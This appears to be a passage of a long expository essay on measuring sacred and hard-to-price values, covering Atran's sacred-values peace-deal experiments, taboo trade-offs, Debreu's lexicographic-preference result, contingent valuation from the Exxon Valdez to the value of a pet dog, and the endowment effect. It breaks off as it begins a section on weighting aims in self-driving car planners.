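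The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to change nothing in practice. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel takes in no refugees in any version, so the Palestinians would give up only a claim.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among participants who opposed compromise but did not consider the issue sacred, but it increased both among absolutists. This contrast appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists.

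The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. If half of a group reacts this way, halving the odds reduces the share to a third. Among settlers, intense support for violence fell by a factor of four. Participants did not think the symbolic versions were more likely to succeed, so they were probably not just reacting to a better chance of lasting peace.

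Participants were reacting to hypothetical deals. They were randomly assigned to read about the added benefit or not, so the evidence for its effect within each group is solid. But people can't be randomly assigned to hold something sacred, so the difference between absolutists and the rest could come from something else that sets the two groups apart, such as how religious they are.

### Why this is more than a high price

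Suppose a settler would accept the loss of the West Bank only if Israel received $500 billion. She would refuse an offer of $100 billion, but she should object to the deal less than she would without the money. If no sum could compensate for the loss, the money should reduce her objection slightly or not at all. A refusal is therefore compatible with any price above the offer, but no price explains why adding money would make her angrier.

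In a second experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life of "peace and prosperity", free of the threat of war or terrorism, rather than money. Absolutists again became more hostile, so their reaction can't be only the distaste for cash that Raz describes.

Another possible explanation is that people draw conclusions from the offer itself. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven would take a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined it when asked to consider a payment, and thinking about payment also lowered participants' belief that the vaccine was safe. Some may have wondered why anyone would pay them to take a safe vaccine. Likewise, an offer of $100 billion could lead people to suspect that a concession is worse than it looks. But the other settlers should then have become suspicious too, and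 they liked the deal better with the money. It's possible that the money outweighed their suspicion.

If a pollster averaged all the settlers' responses, the average might hardly change, because 46% moved one way and 54% the other. The pollster would then wrongly conclude that money makes no difference to settlers.

### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already developed a theory that predicts such anger. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes routine trade-offs, such as money for a house, from taboo ones, which set a sacred value against an ordinary good. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. The theory extends Raz's claim about friends to parents and patriots. Tetlock and colleagues summarise it as "To compare is to destroy." The theory predicts that people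 will condemn someone for even thinking about a taboo trade-off, and more strongly the longer that person thinks about it.

To test this, they had 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In one story he can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who will otherwise die, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In another he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy. The stories also varied in what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Readers then rated his decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

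When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and spending the money on the hospital, outrage averaged 5.41 if he chose the hospital and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. Outrage at saving Johnny averaged 1.51 if Robert decided quickly and about 3.4 if he thought for a long time. When he had to choose between two boys, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37).

Communities differ in which trade-offs they consider taboo. In another of their experiments, markets in things like body organs, votes and adoption rights outraged liberal, conservative and socialist students but hardly bothered libertarians.

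The theory also explains why the symbolic concessions worked. When the other side gives up something sacred too, the exchange looks more like a tragic trade-off than a sale. The same theory implies that such values are hard to measure by asking people about them. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive, not just confusing, to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country are worth in money. Their answers may reflect how they feel about the question rather than how much they value what it asks about.

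### Strong opinions, weakly held

People often compromise on values they call sacred. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, notes that they frequently accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as a routine or tragic one. No country spends its whole budget on saving lives, so every government limits what it will pay to save one, whatever its citizens say about the value of life.

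Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold values they say they would never trade. In one experiment, 49 people imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms ranged from a rare stomach ache to the extinction of several species. Participants who said, for example, that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm were counted as having a protected value. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

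| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had ruled out any harm accepted a tiny risk of it in 43% of cases. In a further experiment, approval also fell as the number of harms rose from 1 to 125, although people with protected values usually claim that the amount doesn't matter. Asking people to think of exceptions weakened their commitments too. Participants who did this for half of the issues went from refusing all trade-offs on 48% of those issues to refusing them on 34%, with little change on the others.

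Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They don't accuse people who profess these values of lying, but compare them to someone who agrees that all apples are red before thinking of a green one. They also suggest measuring trade-offs at small risks and scaling up. If someone accepts a 1-in-10-million chance of a species' extinction for a benefit worth $1,000, scaling up would imply that they value the species at no more than $10 billion.

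That calculation only works if the person takes the small risk into account. Someone who treats a 1 in 10 million risk as zero would accept it even if no sum could compensate for the extinction, and Baron and Leshner acknowledge that some of their participants may have done this. The gradual rise in approval as the risk shrinks doesn't rule this out, because the level below which people ignore a risk may vary from person to person.

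Most of these participants were also students, answering questions about wheat and dolphins for a few dollars. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast such volunteers with the random samples of Israelis and Palestinians in their own research, whose homes and families the conflict directly affects. The peace surveys also didn't include offers that carried a small chance of losing land. A settler might well accept a security arrangement with a slight risk of losing the West Bank and still be furious at an offer to buy it.

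### Refusals as bargaining moves

A negotiator who calls an issue sacred may only be trying to get a better deal. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, describe a third possibility between a real constraint and a bargaining tactic. They call an issue "pseudo-sacred" if negotiators refuse on principle to trade it when they are able to hold out, but trade it when they aren't.

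In one experiment, 212 business students negotiated in pairs, one playing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that regards the forest as sacred. Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate statement of their principles, and the others wrote about their general approach. When both sides expected to do well in court if the talks failed, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles reached no agreement, compared with 4% of the others. When both sides expected to do badly in court, 0% of the pairs who had written about principles and 8% of the others reached no agreement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

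The experiment shows that an appeal to principle does more damage when people can walk away from the negotiation. It is weak evidence about sincere believers, though, because the students playing the tribe had a scoring sheet. They lost 800 points for each grove the company clear-cut and gained 400 for each educational facility it paid for, so two facilities exactly offset the loss of one grove. Because the sheet gave them an exchange rate, they had no reason to behave like people who reject any such exchange.

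Even a sincere believer might give way when the alternative is bad. If a court is likely to let the company cut all four groves, a believer might give up one to save the other three, because sacred land is at stake either way. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognise this possibility. A concession therefore doesn't prove that the earlier refusal was a pose.

### Evidence from people in conflicts

*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports the most recent surveys, but Scott Atran also worked on the 2007 study, so this is not independent confirmation. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, his team surveyed a representative sample of 500 people in Gaza. About a fifth held rule by Islamic law sacred and felt their identity was inseparable from Palestine, and only this group was on balance willing to make major sacrifices for that cause, including fighting and dying. In a 2025 survey of 613 people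 in Taiwan who would be likely to respond to an invasion, including military reservists and first responders, 49% felt the same bond with Taiwan and held democracy sacred.

Neither survey repeated the experiment with added money. But most respondents in the Gaza survey thought an outcome short of eliminating Israel was the most acceptable and realistic, which shows that a population with strong sacred values can still accept a compromise.

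*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that warning non-religious Israelis that continued conflict poses a concrete threat to their country's democracy could also shift their attitudes. This resembles a tragic trade-off, in which they would have to give up one important value to protect another.

Between 2004 and 2013, Atran and his colleagues put hypothetical deals to more than 5,000 Israelis and Palestinians and to leaders on both sides. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, grew angry when they added American aid to a deal without a right of return: "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology for what happened to Palestinians in 1948 would be important but not enough. Benjamin Netanyahu said the Palestinians would have to show that they sincerely accepted Israel, for example by changing their textbooks. Atran acknowledges that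 leaders may have been posturing.

Atran answers the charge that sacred values are only pseudo-sacred by pointing to fighters who die for them. Their deaths show how much they value the cause, but they might still have given it up for a large enough offer. Better evidence of sincerity comes from a test in which his team offered people real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it. Those who refused had no opponent to impress and no reason to expect a better offer.

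Atran also writes that disgust grew with the amount of money in a peace deal. The 2007 study can't confirm this, because it tested each deal with only one sum of money or none. It leaves open whether ten times as much would have made absolutists angrier or won some of them over.

### A strict priority that no utility function can represent

Suppose some absolutists mean exactly what they say. They always prefer a deal with more land, however much money either deal includes, and they consider money only when two deals include the same amount of land. This is a strict priority ordering, like the daughter's refusal to gamble on the watch. It violates continuity, so no expected utility function can represent it. If land and money both vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers can even put the options in the right order, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954.

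Let *x* be the share of the disputed land that a side keeps and *y* the money it receives, in billions of dollars. Assume a utility function *u*(*x*, *y*) gives better options higher numbers. For every share *x*, receiving two billion dollars is better than receiving one, so *u*(*x*, 2) is greater than *u*(*x*, 1). There is a rational number between any two different real numbers, so let *q*(*x*) be a rational number between these two utilities.

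Now take a larger share, *x*′. Because land comes first, *x*′ with one billion is better than *x* with two billion. Therefore

*q*(*x*) < *u*(*x*, 2) < *u*(*x*′, 1) < *q*(*x*′)

So each share of land has a different fraction. But the mathematician Georg Cantor showed in the 19th century that all the fractions fit into one endless numbered list, while the real numbers between 0 and 1 do not. There are therefore more shares of land than fractions, so the function *u* can't exist.

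If land is counted in whole plots, a suitable function does exist, such as the number of plots plus *y*/(1 + *y*), with *y* in billions of dollars. Three plots with $99 billion score 3.99, and four plots without any money score 4, so money can never make up for a plot. But this function ranks outcomes correctly only when they are certain. In an expected utility calculation, a 1% chance of one more plot adds 0.01 and a billion dollars can add 0.5, yet an absolutist would still prefer the chance of land. Debreu's proof also applies to a single indivisible holy site if *x* is the probability of keeping it, because probabilities vary continuously.

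Theorists can represent a strict priority with two numbers for each option, comparing the second only when the first is tied. But as with the risk of fire to the watch, the first number would determine almost every choice. Ignoring very small risks would make the second number matter more often, but small risks add up. A government that takes a 1-in-1,000 risk a thousand times has a 63% chance of at least one loss. Designers who give an AI system rules in strict order of importance face the same problem.

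### When payment changes the deal

A strict priority ordering can't explain why added money made absolutists angrier. In the settlers' deal, Israel gives up the same land with or without the $100 billion, so someone who ranks land first and money second should prefer the deal with the money.

A better explanation is that the two deals involve different acts. In one, Israel gives up land for peace, and in the other it also accepts payment for the land, which an absolutist may see as selling it. *Protected Values* (1997) suggests that such values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. Baron and Leshner mention people who think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

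An ordinary utility function can represent the reaction once the description of a deal includes the sale, as in Chang's example of selling a friend. The numbers here are invented.

| Deal | Loss of land | Money | Selling the land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without money | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| With $100 billion | −10 | +2 | −5 | −13 |

These preferences can satisfy continuity and all the other axioms. But measuring a value by offering payment assumes that the offer changes only how much money people have, and that assumption fails here. If every further $100 billion added 2 points, this person would accept $750 billion. Of that, $500 billion would make up for the land and $250 billion for having sold it, so a survey would overstate the value of the land by half. If the disgust grew faster than the benefit of the money, no offer would be enough.

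Like the appeal to regret in Allais's puzzle, this explanation needs separate support. It implies that absolutists should object less to the same money when it isn't the price of a right, and Atran's interviews offer some evidence that they do. Senior Hamas officials told him that they could consider a practical accommodation on the right of return if Israel apologised, accepted a token number of refugees and made a *diya*, a traditional payment to victims or their heirs that acknowledges a wrong.

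An experiment could settle the matter, which a few interviews with politicians can't. Researchers could offer one random group a sum as the price of a concession and another the same sum as compensation after an apology. A third group would get only the apology, to separate its effect from that of the money. If absolutists were as angry at money offered as compensation as at money offered as a price, their objection to selling would not explain the 2007 results.

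## Asking people what they would pay: an oil spill and a pet dog

Offering people money for something they hold dear can make them angry, so economists usually ask what they would pay to protect it instead. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give to get or keep something, and their willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. When nobody sells the thing, researchers can describe a plan that would provide it and ask people whether they would pay for the plan. Economists call this contingent valuation because the answers depend on the plan described.

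The method became famous through the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On 24 March 1989 the tanker hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. In the same year a US court ruled that damages for harm to natural resources could cover losses to people who never use those resources. Alaska was preparing to sue, so it hired economists to estimate those losses in dollars. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes their work.

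The researchers wanted to estimate in dollars how much ordinary Americans cared about a remote coast. Only about a third of the people they interviewed thought they were likely to visit Alaska some day. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* explains that people may still care about a place they don't expect to visit because they want future generations to have it or feel responsible for looking after it. Economists call this passive use value, and unlike a fishing trip, it leaves no receipts for them to study.

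### A vote on escort ships

The team spent 18 months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the country and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75%. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview describing the spill and a plan to prevent another. Respondents saw photographs of the Sound and its living wildlife, but none of oiled birds, which might have raised their answers. They learned that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years.

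Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, until all tankers had double hulls. The escorts would help prevent accidents and would stop the oil from spreading if one happened. Oil companies would pay part of the cost, and each household would pay a special one-time federal tax. The interviewer read out some reasons other people had given for voting against the plan, such as having more important things to spend the money on. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost their household $10, $30, $60 or $120, with the amount chosen at random for each respondent.

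A vote at a fixed price gives people a reason to be honest. A household that values the plan at $50 does best by voting yes at $30 and no at $60. This only works if respondents believe that the survey might influence the government and that everyone would have to pay. Asking people how much they would pay doesn't give them the same reason to be honest, since someone who expects others to cover the cost can name a low figure, and someone who expects never to be billed can name a high one.

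Support fell from 67% at $10 to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Each respondent then heard a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no, which narrowed down the most they would pay. The second answer is less reliable, because someone who accepted $30 may suspect the government would waste the extra money and turn down $60, even if the plan is worth that much to them.

### From votes to billions

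The two answers place each household in a range. Carson and colleagues estimated the share of households in each one.

| Most the household would pay | Share of households |
|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% |
| More than $250 | 8.8% |

The median household, with half of the others above it and half below, falls between $30 and $60. To get a single figure, the team fitted a curve in which the share of households willing to pay at least *p* dollars is

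share = e^(−(*p*/58.4)^0.558)

Setting the share to one half gives *p* = 58.4 × (ln 2)^(1/0.558), or about $30.30. Multiplying that by the country's 90.8 million English-speaking households gives about $2.8 billion.

That total has a clear political meaning. It is roughly the most that a one-off tax could raise for the plan with the support of a bare majority. It isn't the sum of what the plan was worth to everyone, which requires the mean, and the mean depends heavily on a few generous answers. The team calculated a minimum for it by assuming that every household would pay only the bottom of its range:

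0.029 × $5 + 0.150 × $10 + 0.157 × $30 + 0.157 × $60 + 0.132 × $120 + 0.088 × $250 ≈ $53.60

The 8.8% of households in the top range account for $22 of this, or about two-fifths. On this basis, the national total is $4.9 billion. A curve that allows for some households paying nothing gives a mean of $79 and a total of $7.2 billion, and the original curve gives $97 and $8.8 billion. These estimates all use the same votes but differ in what they assume about people who would pay more than the highest amount they were asked about. Parsons and Myers (2016) show in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation* that methods that don't assume a particular curve also have this problem.

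Exxon settled with the governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of the more than $2 billion it had spent on cleanup and restoration. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) contrasts the survey's total with another estimate of the harm, which put lost recreation in the Sound at $4 million. The Coast Guard later adopted a programme much like the one in the survey. In 1992 a tanker with faulty steering came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it clear.

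### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had also hired economists to test whether such surveys could be trusted. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned visitors to two shopping malls about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. One group read that covering the ponds would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. Each person wrote down the most their household would pay to cover them.

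| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

People said they would pay about 10% more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a court multiplied the payment for 2,000 birds by 100 to get a figure for 200,000, the result would be about 90 times what people said they would pay for that many.

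A common explanation is that people stated what they would give to a good cause, rather than what the birds were worth to them. Naming an amount gave them the satisfaction of contributing, which doesn't increase much with the number of birds. Bishop (2018) finds little evidence that this satisfaction causes the problem, and suggests that the problem may also occur outside surveys.

Carson has a different explanation. The respondents had also read what share of the bird population would die, and the three shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". He thinks many professional ecologists would also have treated these as about the same. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a shopping mall with shares of 1% and 10%, the group given the 10% figure offered considerably more. Carson's explanation is good if people care about the health of a species, but less convincing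 if they care about birds suffocating in oil, because 198,000 more birds would suffocate in the largest case than in the smallest.

### Is some number better than no number?

Billions of dollars were at stake, so the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel chaired by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to settle the dispute. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-conducted survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Its strict guidelines resembled the Alaskan team's methods, with in-person interviews, a vote at a fixed price, and cautious choices throughout. They also called for a scope test, a requirement the Alaskan survey hadn't met. In a scope test, researchers describe a larger good to one group and a smaller good to another, then check that people are willing to pay more for the larger one.

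The Alaskan survey had only indirect evidence on this point. People were willing to pay more if they expected a future spill to do more damage than the last one, and less if they expected it to do less. But that could be because people who care most about the coast also expect the most damage.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, wanted a harder test. Imagine that one group says what it would pay to protect a lake. A second group says how much more it would pay to protect a river, supposing it has already paid for the lake. A third group says what it would pay to protect both. The first two amounts should add up to the third. Diamond and Hausman reported that contingent valuation failed such tests whenever anyone ran them, and concluded that it was unfit for assessing damages or for weighing costs and benefits. When Michael Kemp and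 Christopher Maxwell started from a broad range of public goods and narrowed it down in steps, people valued the last item at about 1/300 of the value others gave it on its own.

Carson replies that economic theory predicts some effect of this kind, because paying for one good leaves less money for the next, and because one protected lake can partly substitute for another. But it is hard to see how a limited budget or an available substitute could shrink a value by a factor of 300. He also points out that students failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. That defends the surveys only by accepting a lower standard for all valuations, including those of familiar goods.

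By 2012 the two sides were further apart. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) wrote that twenty years earlier he had been dubious about the method while Diamond had thought it hopeless, and that Diamond had been right. He named three lasting problems: people say they would pay more than they really would, their willingness to pay differs from their willingness to accept, and their answers barely change with the quantity of the good being valued. He thought such surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making". According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, he would rather have experts supply the values.

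In the same issue, Carson listed 30 scope tests in which people offered more money for the larger good. In two large surveys, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and the other about an Australian conservation zone, they offered almost twice as much. In response to the charge that surveys exaggerate values, he cited a comparison of 83 studies in which survey values averaged 89% of the values economists had inferred from what people actually spent, for instance on travel to a fishing site. This is strong evidence for goods like fishing sites, but economists can make the comparison only for goods that people use. It can't check the disputed part of the method, which is measuring the value of a coast to someone who will never go there.

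Carson's main argument was that officials who refuse to use a survey still have to decide, and a harm left out of their calculation counts as zero. Hausman would reply that a legislature can protect a coast without anyone inventing a price for it. *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013) answered Hausman on behalf of the method's users but called the debate open, which was fair. Both sides also had clients, since Exxon paid for the bird study and Carson has worked for governments on damage claims for most of his career.

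After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In 2017 a team of twenty, including Carson and Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study for Exxon, published a valuation of the damage in the journal *Science*. They again asked people to vote on a one-time tax, but this time they included a scope test. One group read a short list of injuries, with oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation. Another read a longer list that added dolphins, deep-water corals and young sea turtles, among others. The averages were at least $136 per household for the short list and at least $153 for the long one. The team used the second figure to estimate a national total of $17.2 billion.

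The longer list raised the payment by about 12%. A scope test checks only whether people would pay more for the larger good, so this result counts in the method's favour. But nobody knows how much dolphins and corals ought to add, and a respondent who gave most of the money to the Gulf as a cause and a little extra for the dolphins would have answered the same way. In 2015 William Desvousges, who was lead author on the bird study, and two colleagues ran an adding-up test on a survey about rivers and lakes. The amounts people said they would pay for the parts added up to far more than the amount for the whole.

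### A statistical dog

People's attachment to a coast is diffuse, but a dog owner is attached to one animal and pays bills for it. In *Monetizing Bowser*, Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of survey to value a dog's life. They needed the figure to evaluate regulations on things like pet food and pesticides, and they borrowed the method used to evaluate regulations that save human lives.

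Governments value the prevention of human deaths with a quantity called the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and the current US figure is also about $10 million. Much of the evidence comes from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, which reflect what they accept for a small added risk of death rather than for certain death.

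In May 2018, thousands of American dog owners read about a new strain of canine flu that would give their dog a 12% chance of dying within the year. A vaccine would cut the chance to 2%. The survey used the dog's own name and a random price between $5 and $3,000, and asked whether the owner would pay it. The average willingness to pay came out at $676, so the value of a statistical dog's life was

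$676 ÷ 0.10 = $6,760

Put another way, ten owners would pay $6,760 between them and save one of their ten dogs, without knowing whose.

That number depends heavily on two conventions. Because people agree to imaginary bills more readily than to real ones, the researchers counted a yes only if the owner was at least 8 out of 10 sure of it. Counting every yes would have given $12,910. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, reports that such certainty scales can bring stated payments down to the level of actual ones. The researchers also had to decide how far to extend the curve beyond the highest price in the survey, since about 14% of owners who heard a price between $2,500 and $3,000 still said yes. They stopped at $15,000. Stopping at $10,000 would have given $5,010, and at $20,000, $8,320. They recommended a value of $10,000, "a very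 round number", because they thought their direct estimate was probably too low.

One group of owners heard about a weaker vaccine that cut the risk from 12% to 6%. They would pay $603 on average, which implies that a dog is worth $10,050. That payment is 89% of what owners would pay for the stronger vaccine, for 60% of the protection. Carlson and colleagues take the lower payment as a sign that owners responded to quantity, but the evidence is weak. The margins of error are so wide that owners may have ignored the size of the risk, or may have scaled their payments exactly in proportion to the protection, which would have meant paying about $406.

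The survey values also reflected little of the owners' attachment to their dogs. Owners who regarded their dog as a companion valued it at $7,190 on average, compared with $6,300 for other owners. Beliefs about the flu and the vaccine made a far larger difference. Owners who believed both that the flu was likely to arrive and that a vaccine was plausible averaged $12,700, compared with $6,040 for the rest.

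### Why nobody would sell the dog for $10,000

An owner who pays $676 for the vaccine lowers the dog's risk of dying by 10 percentage points, so nine times out of ten the vaccine makes no difference to whether the dog lives. Multiplying $676 by ten to value the dog's life assumes that the last ten points of risk, between probable and certain death, are worth no more than the first ten. Carlson and colleagues compare this to a family that limits its spending on making the house safer for a grandmother, but spends everything it has once she has fallen. In another researcher's survey, 10 out of 190 people claimed they would pay more than $100,000 for surgery to save a pet dog.

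Savings also limit what owners can pay but not what they can refuse. Someone with $3,000 in the bank can't pay more than that for an operation without borrowing, but could turn down $50,000 for the dog. Owners also have a reason to refuse because selling the dog would be disloyal, like selling a friend.

These objections hardly matter for a rule on pet food, because the rule changes small risks for millions of dogs and nobody knows which ones it will save. If it prevented 100 deaths, the benefit would be $1 million. The US Food and Drug Administration had used $2,434 per dog, based on a survey about vets' bills for dogs that were already ill. Weimer and Vining (2024) present the newer value for this kind of analysis in *You Bet Your (Dog's) Life*. But Carlson and colleagues also suggest it as a starting point for divorces in which only one partner can keep the dog, and for compensation when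 someone wrongfully kills one. In those cases a particular person loses a particular dog, so the average amount people would pay to reduce a small risk is a poor measure of the loss. Using it may still leave the owner better off, since courts generally award only the dog's market price.

### Mugs

People ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, even when loyalty is not involved. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported experiments in which they gave coffee mugs to half of the students in a class and let them trade with the other half. They assigned the mugs at random, so about half of the mugs should have changed hands. In the first experiment, no more than four of the 22 mugs changed hands in any round. The typical owner wanted about $5.25, and the typical buyer offered less than $3. Thaler had already given the name "endowment effect" to people's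 tendency to ask more for a thing once they own it.

Owners might have asked for more because the gift of a mug had made them slightly richer. To check, the researchers added a third group, who could choose between a mug and money. These choosers were as rich as the owners and faced the same options, but didn't yet have the mug. Owners wanted $7.12, choosers treated $3.12 as equal to a mug, and buyers offered $2.87. So nearly all of the gap between owners and buyers came from owners' reluctance to give up the mug, rather than buyers' reluctance to give up money. In an earlier experiment by Knetsch, 89% of students given a mug declined to swap it for a chocolate bar, and 90% of those given the chocolate declined to swap it for a mug.

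Kahneman and his colleagues attribute this to loss aversion. Others attribute it to how the experiments were run. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap for mugs disappeared when they trained people in how the pricing worked, let them practise and kept their answers anonymous. People in the earlier experiments may just have been following the habit of asking high and bidding low. Andrea Isoni and colleagues later repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but found one for lottery tickets. John List found that experienced dealers in sports cards showed little or no endowment effect. This also fits loss aversion if dealers, who hold cards to sell them, don't feel a sale as a loss.

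Hanemann had shown in 1991 that a large gap can also arise without any psychological effect, when money can't buy a substitute for the thing lost, which may be true of a wild coast but isn't true of a mug. But the argument needs strong assumptions when the sums are small. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a household on $50,000 that would pay at most $25,000 to prevent a loss would need $50,000 to make up for it, while one that would pay at most $30 would need only $30.02. For a household that would pay $30 to demand hundreds, extra money would have to be almost useless in making up for the coast, even when the household has received very little of it.

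In the studies that John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell collected in 2002, willingness to accept averaged about seven times willingness to pay, and Carson notes that the gap was similar with real and hypothetical money. The choice of question can therefore matter more than any of the statistics. The public legally owned Prince William Sound, so the right measure of its loss was what people would have accepted to allow the spill. Carson and colleagues instead asked what people would pay, because respondents don't think of the coast as theirs to sell and so find the other question implausible. They consider their $2.8 billion figure cautious partly because they asked about paying.

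The household agent from the first section faces the same choice. The daughter might pay $500 to get her father's watch back from a thief but turn down $2,000 for it from a dealer. Because the watch is hers, an agent deciding whether to sell it should use the second figure. It shouldn't attribute the whole difference to love for her father, since students asked double what others would pay for a mug they had owned for a few minutes.

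### People who won't give a figure

Some people refuse to say what they would pay. In the bird survey, 17% of respondents gave an answer that wasn't a number, and another 8% wrote zero in protest rather than because they would pay nothing. Desvousges and colleagues left out both groups, as is common, along with a few people whose figures were implausibly high. Leaving people out amounts to assuming that they resemble those who answered. The remaining respondents averaged about $82 across the three versions. If the refusals and protests had counted as zero, the average would have been about $61.

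Voting on a fixed price hides most of these objections. In a separate survey about oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues had to exclude 32% of the people who named their own figure but only 2% of those who voted on a fixed price. The objectors had probably not changed their minds. A person who thinks that nature has no price can still vote, and that vote looks like any other. In the Alaskan survey, about 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. Carson and colleagues kept their votes, most of which reduced the total, and counted "not sure" as a no. If these protesters had voted like otherwise similar people, the median would have been $37 instead of $30.

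People may refuse to pay $10 because they don't care about the coast, can't spare the money, doubt the plan, or are furious with Exxon. Someone who agrees to pay $250 might have stopped at $260 or given everything they had. Asking how much money people would accept in return for allowing a spill would separate those last two cases, but if even one person would refuse any sum, the average becomes infinite, and the analyst has to drop that person or make up a limit.

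### Answers that depend on the question

Hausman's harshest charge is that respondents are "inventing their answers on the fly". Many psychologists believe something similar about preferences in general, that people often construct a value when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than already having one. The classic evidence is from 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. In a typical pair, one gamble gave a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and the other an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer gamble but, when asked for prices, put a higher price on the riskier one. People focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the prize when they set a price, and there is no better reason to treat one answer as their real preference than the other.

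*Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016) collects oddities of this sort that appear in both surveys and real purchases, and treats the resemblance as a strength of the surveys. It is a strength if the aim is to predict what people will do. According to Carson, surveys worded almost the same as an actual ballot have predicted the result well. But if real choices also depend on the question, the resemblance doesn't show that either the surveys or the choices measure a value that existed beforehand.

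The Alaskan team has one piece of evidence that people weren't just making up numbers. Two years after the first survey, another organisation gave the same questionnaire to a new national sample and got almost identical results. Random answers wouldn't have matched so closely, but the questionnaire itself might have produced the match by taking both samples through the same 40 minutes of maps, photographs and reasons.

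How much this matters depends on what the survey is used for. In a tax referendum, people vote on one plan at one price, so a survey that copies the ballot can predict the vote even if respondents make up their minds during the interview. A survey used to claim damages for the spill in Prince William Sound has no ballot to copy, because the public never had to decide whether to sell the Sound.

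## Weighing several aims at once: driving, donated livers and chatbot effects on people

A voter in a tax referendum weighs one plan against one price, but many automated systems have to balance several aims, and some do it many times a second. A self-driving car should arrive quickly, ride smoothly and avoid hurting anyone, and these aims conflict when it comes up behind a cyclist.

### Risk, comfort and time in one cost

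Engineers usually calculate the risk of a possible path as an expected value, the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. The car's planner, the software that chooses its path, multiplies each aim by a weight, adds the results into one cost (a reward with the sign reversed) and picks the path with the lowest cost.

Suppose the car can stay behind the cyclist, wait for a gap and pass widely, or pass at once. Severity runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for a death, so the risk is roughly the number of deaths per billion such manoeuvres, with lesser injuries counted as fractions. The weight on risk is *w*, and the numbers are invented:

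cost = *w* × risk + discomfort + seconds of delay

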